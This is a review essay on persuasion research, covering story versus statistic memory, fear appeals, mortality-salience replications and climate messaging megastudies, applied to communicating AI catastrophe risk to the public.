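In 2024, Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no effect. They estimated that the kind of victim explained none of the variation in donations, and their data were consistent with at most 0.3%. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 results had found an average effect of r = .05, but the three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 41 results and allowed for selective publication, the average fell to r = .002.

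A second well-known version of the experiment also failed to replicate. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people offered more to save one sick child, shown with a name and a photograph, than to save a group of eight. When other researchers repeated the study with 1,835 Americans, neither naming the children nor changing their number affected how much people would give.

These failures involve donations, and a story could make people more worried about a danger without making them more generous, so they do not refute Ward and colleagues. But they remove much of the reason to expect the result in advance, which matters more for a small effect with p = .016 than it would for a large one. Anyone planning a campaign around a single victim should wait for a replication, or at least not expect a large benefit.

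### Making the reader the victim

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make a danger vivid by putting the reader in the story. Participants answered questions about their lives, then spent about six minutes writing as if a policy failure had affected them, while an AI system suggested how to continue each passage. In one experiment (1,007 people), the failure was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In another (894 people), it was a cyberattack on satellites. A second group read a ready-made story on the same issue, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

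Writing about themselves made people feel the issue was closer to their own lives than reading the ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effects on policy attitudes varied much more. Compared with reading the ready-made story, writing raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and for satellite security by 0.54. Compared with unrelated writing, it raised support for science funding by 0.10, which could be chance, and for satellite security by 0.67.

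Subtracting one set of results from the other gives the effect of the ready-made stories alone. Compared with writing about a celebrity, reading them made the issues feel about half a standard deviation closer, but support for science funding was 0.06 lower and support for satellite security only 0.13 higher. People can evidently feel much closer to a problem without changing their minds about what to do. The ready-made and personal stories also differed in content (the ready-made one on science funding was about a girl whose cancer was cured), so personalisation may not explain the whole gap between their effects.

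The satellite result is more interesting for someone worried about AI, because participants had not lived through the danger and the effect on support was large. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue. But Ashkinaze and colleagues had no group that read only the facts about satellites. They showed that one kind of story can have a larger effect than another, but a page of evidence might have worked as well as either.

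## Which change of belief lasts longer?

Someone who warns about a slow, hard-to-test risk needs the new belief to last until a vote or a law that may be years away, with little new evidence to support it in the meantime. For that purpose, a message that shifts beliefs by three points for a year is worth more than one that shifts them by ten points for a weekend. A fundraiser, by contrast, needs a donor to stay persuaded only until he pays.

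Most experiments that compare stories with statistics measure beliefs right after people read the message. If the effects of stories and statistics fade at different rates, the one that changes beliefs less at first could have the larger effect later.

### One day later

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) measured how fast stories and statistics lose their effect on beliefs. In the main experiment, 984 participants learned about three invented products. They estimated the probability that a randomly chosen customer review of each product was positive, and an accurate estimate improved their chance of winning $30. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so without further information the sensible answer was 50%.

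Participants then received more information about two of the products. For one, they saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For the other, they learned whether a single review was positive or negative and read the story behind it. In one story, a customer gets stale fish from a rude waiter and decides never to come back. Everyone guessed immediately and again the next day, without seeing the information a second time.

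| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on belief immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Effect on belief the next day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled what kind of information they had and whether it was favourable | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had the larger effect at first, which is reasonable because it usually summarised many reviews and the story described only one. By the next day, the story's effect was more than twice as large as the statistic's.

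Suppose a statistic raises a reader's estimate of some danger by 20 points and a story raises it by 15. At those rates, the statistic's effect the next day is 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 points and the story's is 15 × 0.68 = 10.2. To match the story by then, the statistic would have to start about 2.5 times as strong as the story (0.68 / 0.27), at nearly 38 points. These rates are a poor guide to the days that follow. At a loss of 32% a day, the story would have only one of its 15 points left after a week, but people usually forget quickly at first and then more slowly.

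### Forgetting and interference

Few participants ended up with a slightly weaker version of their first belief. Those who remembered what kind of information they had received, and whether it was favourable, hardly changed their guesses on average. This was true for both stories and statistics. Those who did not remember went back to guessing roughly 50%. The statistics lost more of their effect than the stories because more people forgot them altogether.

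Graeber and colleagues explain this with a model in which similar memories compete. When a question prompts someone to search her memory, she may retrieve the wrong item, and the risk is greater if the wrong items resemble the right one. In the simplest version, the probability of retrieving the right memory is

P = 1 / (1 + s₁ + s₂ + …),

where each s is the similarity between the right memory and one of the others, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With two competing memories that each have a similarity of 0.9, the probability is 1 / 2.8, or 36%. With similarities of 0.2, it is 1 / 1.4, or 71%. "4 of 13" is easy to confuse with other numbers, whereas Justin's stale fish resembles very little else.

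The model predicts that the gap between stories and statistics depends on how much else people have to remember, and it does. With only one product, the story and the statistic lost about the same amount of their effect. With three and then six products, the statistic lost much more, while the story's losses grew only a little.

Similar stories also interfere with one another. In another experiment, participants read reviews of a café, a restaurant and a bar. The next day, the story about the bar moved beliefs by 4.4 points if the other stories were about food and service, but by only 1.3 points if all three were about interior design. Even 4.4 points was less than a quarter of the story's immediate effect, so the story had faded about as much as the statistics in the main experiment. One likely reason is that the other two reviews were negative and the review of the bar was positive, so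 anyone who mixed them up moved in the wrong direction. Still, films the audience has seen about rogue AI can interfere with a new story on the subject, and the model implies that people will remember the story better if it differs from those films.

Emotion seems to matter less than distinctive detail. Participants correctly recalled 27% of statistics, 49% of stories with neutral details, and 61% of stories whose details matched the verdict.

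If detail helps people remember, they should also remember a statistic better after adding detail to it. Graeber and colleagues tested this with 666 people by asking some of them to imagine a typical review and write it down. This made no real difference to their immediate guesses, but the next day the information still changed their beliefs by 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for the others. Those figures combine people who saw a statistic with people who saw a single review without its story, but the results for the two groups were similar. A campaigner who has only a number could therefore ask readers to picture a typical case, though the gain of 1.9 points is much smaller than the advantage stories had in the main experiment.

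### Weeks and months later

A one-day delay is short, and nobody had an opinion about the invented products beforehand. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a single story with a non-story message and questioned people again 1 to 180 days later (62 on average). All but two were about health. The figures show the advantage of stories in standard deviations (d), with 95% confidence intervals.

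| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

Stories kept a small advantage in changing attitudes and intentions. They also had a small advantage in changing behaviour, but no clear advantage in changing beliefs. Petty and Cacioppo's theory suggests that the effects of stories should fade faster, because absorbed readers think less about the arguments, but these results show no sign of that.

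Oschatz and Marker conclude that the effects of stories and other messages fade together. But if both had lost half their effect, the gap between them would also have halved. The gap stayed the same, so either both kinds of message kept most of their effect or stories lost theirs more slowly. The comparison cannot show which, because it does not include people who received no message.

It is also doubtful that the advantage lasts six months. Across the experiments, it shrank by about 0.002 for each extra day of delay. Over 62 days that adds up to about 0.12, most of the average advantage of 0.16, although Oschatz and Marker describe the daily decline as close to zero. The trend is very rough because it is based on only 14 studies.

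The result for beliefs looks different from the review experiment's result partly because the tasks differed. Participants who guessed about reviews had to reconstruct an arbitrary number, which they could do only if they remembered the information. A smoker, however, can keep a new attitude to smoking long after she has forgotten the leaflet that changed it. The health researchers also compared stories with brochures and educational videos, which contain more memorable detail than "4 of 13". After two months, people may have forgotten the details of the stories too. The interval for beliefs is also wide enough to include a fairly large advantage for stories.

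Beliefs about AI risk could resemble either case. Someone who reads that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% has only a number to remember, like the participants who saw review counts, and will probably soon forget it. But someone who concludes that AI companies are reckless can keep that attitude without remembering any figures.

Two trials of messages about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, followed people for longer than a day. In *Examining Long-Term Effects of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Recommendation Messages*, Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) followed up 978 Japanese mothers after four months. Three groups had read the same statistics. One of these had also read a story told by a cancer patient, and another had read one told by a patient's mother. Straight after reading, all three groups were more willing to vaccinate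 their daughters, and the mother's story with statistics had increased willingness more than statistics alone. Four months later, the increase had disappeared in all three groups. Okuhara and colleagues suggest that their stories were too short and dull to remember.

The other trial, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues' *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), compared written material with conversation. The participants were 1,297 parents of children who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status the parents did not know. They rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. About a week later, one group spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words from their government's health agency. Two other groups spent at least three minutes with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and information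 about each parent's main reason for hesitating. A control group received nothing.

Immediately afterwards, the written material raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by d = 0.53, the chatbot in its usual style by 0.48, and a chattier version with shorter replies by 0.33. After 45 days, only the parents who had read the written material still had significantly higher intentions than the control group, by 0.17. None of the messages increased the number of children who got the vaccine.

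This result contrasts with the political experiments, in which conversations with AI persuaded people more than a written message did. Three minutes may be too short for a chatbot to provide much information, which is its main advantage. The parents may also have trusted a health agency more than a chatbot, and campaigners on AI risk have no equally familiar agency to quote. But the evidence that the effect of the written material lasted longer is only suggestive. Sehgal and colleagues recruited fewer parents than planned, and more people dropped out of the chatbot groups. Also, even when one group is significantly ahead of the control group and another is not, the two may not differ reliably from each other.

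### After a correction

People can also lose a belief because someone tells them it was wrong. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), two of whom also worked on the memory experiments, studied what remains of the belief afterwards in *Learning From False Stories*. They had 1,500 people estimate what share of analysts thought well of each of four invented companies, again starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph explaining it. They later learned whether the analyst had been talking about that company or a different one. If it was a different one, their estimates should have returned to 50%.

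People who had seen only the verdict ended up 1.3 points from 50%, in the direction of the verdict. Those who had also read or watched the explanation ended up 4.2 points away. The gap was about the same in another experiment, where participants knew beforehand that the analyst was describing a different company (3.5 points with the explanation, 0.5 without). About a third of the extra effect appeared among people who said the explanation had not influenced them.

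Musolff and colleagues think that a vivid description makes people picture a good or bad company, and that people cannot fully undo this when they discard the information. In support, they report that explanations with a neutral tone left an effect only 0.9 points larger than the bare verdict did, a difference that could be due to chance. But one-sided written explanations left an effect only 2.4 points larger, and the gap between 0.9 and 2.4 could also be due to chance.

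The explanations praised or criticised a company's management without recounting any events, so they were hardly stories. Participants also gave their final answers within minutes, so the experiment does not show how long the leftover effect lasts. Bare figures can also continue to affect beliefs after they are retracted. *Learning versus Unlearning*, a set of experiments on retracted information, found that people adjust their beliefs about a third less in response to a retraction than to equivalent new information. If a campaigner spreads a false account of an AI accident, some of the alarm will therefore probably outlast the correction.

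### Saying it again

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study in which 2,588 people received either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. Three messages did not persuade people more than one did, but their effect lasted longer. After one week, durability was 32% for a single message and 83% for three. By eight weeks the difference had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

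Opponents can also repeat their messages. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) surveyed Americans four times and varied what they read about climate change. Science articles made their beliefs more accurate, but Porter told GW Today (*Study*) that these gains were "fleeting" and that articles casting doubt on the science almost eliminated them.

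A campaigner who can send only three messages would therefore do better to send them in the last weeks before a vote than two months earlier. That works for a referendum with a fixed date, but for a risk that may take decades to arrive, somebody would have to keep repeating the warning for years, and the longest of these experiments lasted about six months.

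## Does fear move people or make them turn away?

A campaign that repeats a warning for years has to decide how frightening to make it. A message that describes a threat to get people to act is called a fear appeal, and researchers have argued about such messages since the 1950s. Supporters think fear makes people pay attention and look for a way to escape the danger, while opponents think it makes them look for a way to stop feeling afraid, which is often easier. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts three such reactions that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953: people let their minds wander, turn against the speaker, or forget and play down the threat.

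People still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain how fear could both move people and make them turn away. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements a person makes when she receives a warning. She first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there. In 1988, for example, US officials advised most households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple,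 but few people responded, because most thought their own homes were safe.

If the threat seems serious, she considers whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she thinks both are true, she tries to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen. Otherwise she tries to control her fear, and may avoid the subject, deny that she is at risk, or decide that someone is manipulating her. In either case, the perceived threat determines how strongly she reacts.

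Witte calls the level at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy the critical point. When people have moderate confidence in the remedy, a more frightening message persuades them more until they reach that point, after which they stop trying to address the danger and manage their fear instead. People with high confidence never reach it, while those with low confidence reach it immediately. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it is hard to predict where the critical point lies. This makes the idea hard to test, because a message's failure can easily be explained afterwards by saying it went past that point.

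Witte suggests that people see nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology as high in threat and low in efficacy. AI catastrophe probably belongs with them. If so, a warning that offers no remedy would mostly lead people to control their fear. But the model fits such risks awkwardly. Witte counts angry protest by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, yet if only the government can make the reactor safer, protest may be the most useful thing they can do. The model works better for sunscreen and condoms, where the person in danger can also prevent the harm.

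Emphasizing remedies still seems sensible for collective risks. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation.

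### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis described here, supports the use of fear. It combined experiments with 27,372 participants in total, comparing people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The figures, given with 95% confidence intervals, show how far the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction.

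| Type of message | Effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35) | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) | 154 |
| Recommending a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) | 166 |

If people were evenly split on a question, the average effect would raise agreement from 50% to 61%. As Witte's model predicts, messages worked better when they included a statement that the remedy was effective or that people could carry it out. But messages without one also worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired. They also found no sign that highly frightening messages did better or worse than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), although that estimate comes from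 only 21 samples and is imprecise.

Frightening messages also produce defensive reactions. In *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a French version of their 2000 paper, Allen and Witte (2004) report that stronger fear appeals changed attitudes (r = .14), intentions (.11) and behaviour (.15), but increased denial, avoidance and similar reactions slightly more (.20). People who reacted more defensively changed less (−.18). Supporters and opponents of fear appeals can therefore both point to real effects, but on average stronger appeals still changed behaviour in the intended direction.

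The model's central prediction had less support. According to *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000, the English original), people were most defensive when strong fear came with weak efficacy. The model implies that such messages should also persuade poorly, yet they were more persuasive than messages in which both threat and efficacy were weak. The meta-analysis found that threat and efficacy each increased persuasion, but did not find that the effect of one depended on the other. It had few studies for that test, so it could have missed a real interaction.

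These averages don't show that fear itself persuades people. When an experiment included a group that received no message, Tannenbaum and colleagues used that group as the comparison, so part of the effect may come from the information in the message. Only 71 of their 248 samples had a measure of how frightened people felt. The results also varied a great deal between samples, and chance doesn't explain about 85% of that variation.

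Evidence on behaviour is thinner than evidence on attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok reaches less favourable conclusions about fear. Across eight comparisons, it found an average effect on behaviour of only d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

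### Risks that nobody can avert alone

Few of these experiments concerned a danger like AI catastrophe. Only 13 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, about 5%, dealt with the environment or society. Far more dealt with smoking, cancer or sexually transmitted disease. Unlike smokers, who can reduce their own risk by quitting, people cannot protect themselves from an AI catastrophe by changing only their own behavior.

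There is little evidence on fear messages about environmental and social dangers, and it is mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) estimates an effect of only 0.06, from 11 comparisons, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. The 2022 estimate covers only intentions and behaviour, whereas the earlier one also includes attitudes. Fear may therefore change what people think about a collective danger more than what they do about it, but the two estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

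In a 1965 experiment, Powell warned some listeners of harm to themselves, others of harm to their families and others of harm to the nation. The warning about family changed attitudes in the intended direction (d = 0.84), the warning about the listeners themselves had the opposite effect (d = −0.52), and the warning about the nation had almost no effect (d = 0.01). Each comparison included fewer than 30 people, so these results are weak evidence, but they justify repeating the experiment.

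Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of efficacy, which earlier researchers had often combined. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 with a statement that the remedy worked and 0.18 without one. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy (self-efficacy) added nothing: the effect was 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without. This would help AI campaigners, who cannot honestly tell most people that they have much power over the outcome. However, the evidence is weak, because only one experiment in the collection varied self-efficacy by itself.

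Response efficacy is also harder to promise for AI. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but a letter to a legislator reduces the danger only if enough other people write, the legislature passes the law and the law restrains the relevant companies, including those abroad. A reader can doubt any of these steps. A campaigner who wants to use the health findings should explain how a particular law would prevent a particular accident, because telling people to write to their representative doesn't give them a reason to think writing would help.

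### Fear and hope about AI

One experiment directly tested the effect of fear in messages about AI risk. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles said that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

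The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% of people rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the four groups were of equal size, that is about 6 people compared with 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share who answered "extremely low" was a third as large among readers of the fear article as in the control group. If fear had driven many readers into denial, that share should have been larger than in the control group.

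Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that hope works better than fear at raising support.

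People who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, and feeling hopeful did not explain why readers of the hope article favoured it. The hope article seems to have made up for producing less fear by convincing readers that regulation would work and by being more believable. This fits the health research on response efficacy. The results also suggest a drawback of fear, because readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

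The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less. Readers who have just learned that experts are making progress may see less need to stop. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

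Johanna advises caution about the results. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, added that the study used only one article for each emotion, so the articles might have differed in some other way that mattered. Separating the effect of fear from the effect of an article's quality would take several articles for each emotion.

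### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues raise a more specific objection to frightening messages about AI. They expect most people to dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because, they claim, people avoid reminders of their own death. They suggest that people already active in AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and still act.

The argument relies on terror management theory, the idea that people would be terrified if they dwelt on the fact that they will die, so they protect themselves by holding on to a worldview that gives life meaning, such as a religion or love of country, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. According to the theory, people reminded of death first push the thought away or find reasons why it does not apply to them yet. Once they stop consciously thinking about it, they defend their worldview and self-esteem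 more strongly. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it.

That finding has not held up. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) had 21 laboratories repeat the experiment with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories had help from the original researchers, but the effect did not appear with or without it, or under any other conditions. *Many Labs 4* leaves open whether the original result was a false positive or depended on conditions that nobody understands or that no longer exist. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the data under many different assumptions and mostly found evidence against the effect, which is a stronger conclusion than a failure to detect it. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional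 and novel measures* reports two more failed experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical blog post, discusses a meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues of more than 800 earlier studies of terror management theory. The simple average across these studies is a robust effect, but the pattern of results shows clear signs that researchers selectively reported results that fitted the theory.

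*Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife, 2025) reports that, across 22 laboratories and 3,447 participants, reminding people of death made them think about it, as the theory predicts. However, these thoughts were more common straight after the reminder than after a delay, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people immediately pushed thoughts of death away.

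The fear appeal experiments offer a more direct check, because 89 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples heard a message that explicitly mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that the theory's predictions failed, but their figures give it slightly more support than that suggests. When researchers measured responses on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, which they take to mean no difference, but requiring no overlap is a strict test. A direct comparison suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

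Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first. The messages also differed in subject and recommendation, so something else could explain the gap. The gap is also one of many comparisons in the paper. Even if it is real, the messages that mentioned death still persuaded people, with an effect of 0.35 more than two weeks later. That does not support the claim that most of the public will dismiss a warning about extinction. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own test, existential risk ranked last among the themes, but people can find a message about it less compelling than one about jobs without avoiding thoughts of death.

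People may also avoid a frightening advertisement by changing the channel, which experiments rarely detect. Allen and Witte note that researchers do not know how often viewers do this. If an advertisement persuades those who watch it but drives many others away, an experiment will record the persuasion but miss the viewers who left.

### Fatalism

Fatalists, unlike people in denial, accept that a danger is real, but they believe nothing anyone does will change the outcome. A study that measures only perceived risk will therefore count them as persuaded. In the Oxford experiment, the 9% who called the risk "extremely high" could include both future campaigners and people who had lost hope.

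Other Oxford results suggest that despair was not the main response. The fear article increased support for a pause and made people slightly more willing to discuss the risks, and fatalists would have little reason to do either. But agreeing with a policy in a survey takes little effort, and fear may affect more demanding actions differently. In a climate experiment across 63 countries, gloomy messages encouraged people to share information but not to put in effort.

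Fatalism might also take longer to develop than most experiments last. For about 80% of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, researchers measured responses on the day people received the message. Someone who reads one alarming article may write to her representative that evening, but if she reads fifty over three years and sees no law pass, she may reasonably conclude that writing does not work.

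## What experiments on climate change show

People have been reading alarming articles about climate change for more than thirty years, and researchers have tested more ways of warning the public about it than about any other slow, hard-to-test risk. Most of their experiments measured the effect of one message on one outcome in one country, so the results are hard to compare. Researchers have therefore recently run tournaments, large experiments in which they randomly assign each person one of many messages and then ask everyone the same questions.

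### Eleven approaches in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked behavioural scientists to propose approaches that had worked before. In an experiment with 59,440 participants, they tested eleven of these approaches against a control group that read a passage from a novel.

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain over the control group |
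|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information | Gloomy messages about the consequences | 12.1 percentage points |
| Planting trees by doing a tedious task | None | None |

Participants could plant trees by searching screens of numbers for certain combinations. Each page they finished, up to eight, paid for a real tree. No approach led people to finish more pages than the control group did, and four led them to finish fewer, including all three that came first on the other outcomes.

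The gloomy messages had the most uneven results. They made people more willing to share information, including many doubters, but they reduced tree planting. They also lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming threat may see little point in planting a tree. But the tree-planting task came at the end of the survey, and the approaches that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. Adjusting for time did not remove all the negative effects, but writing the letter, which isn't gloomy, also reduced tree planting. The results are therefore weak evidence that gloom in particular discourages effort.

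Sharing was a much easier test, because people can post a fact about cutting down on meat and dairy without changing their minds, and participants only had to say whether they would post it. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a British study, suggests that the type of negative emotion may also matter. Participants who felt fear were more supportive of climate policy, while those who felt dread were not, though the study did not test whether the fear caused the support.

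The gains in belief were small partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100. People who were unsure about climate change gained more. An accompanying web tool lets campaigners look up what worked in a particular country, but they should use it cautiously. For example, telling people that scientists agree appears to have raised policy support by 9% in Romania, but only 411 Romanians took part, or about 34 per group, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

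### Later tournaments

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. In the exercise that most increased intentions to act, participants imagined themselves in a bad future that people could have prevented. This exercise also increased anger, fear and perceived risk. Writing a letter to a child increased intentions to act almost as much.

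Telling people how various actions affect emissions convinced them that those actions mattered more, but did not make them more willing to act. This counts against the advice from fear research to emphasise that the remedy works, although lowering a carbon footprint is a different kind of remedy from passing a law.

The exercise that most increased willingness to share news articles asked participants to write why climate headlines mattered to people they knew. It raised willingness to share by 16% without reducing intentions to act. People can evidently be persuaded to pass on a message without gloom. However, Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions, so they could have missed it if an exercise made people less willing to do tedious work.

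*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. It measured advocacy, which is closer to what political campaigners want, through actions such as signing petitions, promising to attend a march and giving money. Telling participants about successful climate campaigns, and that taking part would make them happier, had the largest effect, raising public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. A message that paired threats with solutions was less effective.

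An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure raised financial advocacy by 6 points overall and by 7 among Republicans, whom most of the other approaches hardly moved. It also increased real donations more than any other approach. An appeal to patriotism was the most effective at getting people to write letters to their representative, which Goldwert and colleagues then delivered. The odds ratio of 1.27 implies a rise from 41% in the control group to about 47%.

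So some messages do lead people to take political action, at least within the same survey. It is unknown whether the effect lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up two weeks later. The tournament also did not measure belief, so it is a better guide to mobilising people who accept a danger than to convincing those who don't.

### Telling people that scientists agree

A climate campaigner can also try to change one belief in the hope that other beliefs will change too. At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, but most people think the figure is lower. According to the gateway belief model, correcting this mistake makes people more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it, which in turn increases their support for action.

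*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Most saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, while a control group read unrelated news. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. Van der Linden and colleagues then estimated how strongly a change in each belief predicted a change in the next.

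Their estimates imply a very small effect on support for action. A rise of 12.8 points in perceived agreement predicts a rise of about 1.5 points in belief that climate change is happening, 1.9 in belief that humans cause it and 1.3 in worry, all on scales from 0 to 100. Multiplying these by their links to support for action gives

(1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.3 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5 points.

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, objected that the 2015 paper never reported whether people who saw the message ended up more supportive than the control group. He made that comparison and found a difference of 2.5 points, which could easily have been chance (p = .28). He also argued that the links between the later beliefs were only correlations, since nobody had randomly assigned those beliefs. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that it is better to compare how much each person's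 answers changed. By that test, the message had increased worry and the belief that humans cause climate change, but the results for support were mixed. They also pointed to a replication with more than 6,000 Americans in which the message affected every outcome.

Kahan's comparison was too small to settle the question. With only about 100 people in the control group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, twelve times what the model predicts. His objection to the correlations is stronger, because someone can become more worried and more supportive during the same survey without the worry causing the support.

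A much larger experiment supports the first part of the model but provides little evidence for the last. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave the 97% message to some of their 10,527 participants, who on average had put the figure at 85%. The message clearly raised perceived agreement among scientists (d = 0.47). It had small effects on belief that climate change is real (0.06), belief that humans cause it (0.10) and worry about it (0.05), and no clear effect on support for public action (0.02, interval −0.03 to 0.08).

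That last figure is about what the 2015 estimates predict. Half a point on a 100-point scale is roughly 0.02 standard deviations, given how much answers varied in the first experiment. Correcting people's estimates may slightly increase policy support, as the model predicts, but by too little to matter to a campaign that sends the message once. The effects may not last either. Kahan cites a 2016 experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message increased belief in human-caused climate change but not support for policies, and that gain had disappeared six months later.

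The message at least does not divide people further. In the 27 countries, it raised the estimates of right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists more than other people's, mainly because their estimates started lower. A second version added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this did not increase worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues suggest this may be because 88% is not high enough to impress anyone and because participants had already guessed about 84%.

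Opponents can also sway the public by making scientists seem divided. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered perceived scientific agreement, which in turn tended to lower belief in human-caused climate change.

Agreement among ordinary people seems no more persuasive. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* examined three messages about what other people think or do, all from the 63-country tournament, and found that none increased belief in climate change. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, believers who learned how many others shared their views became very slightly more willing to speak up (d = 0.05), but no more willing to change how they live.

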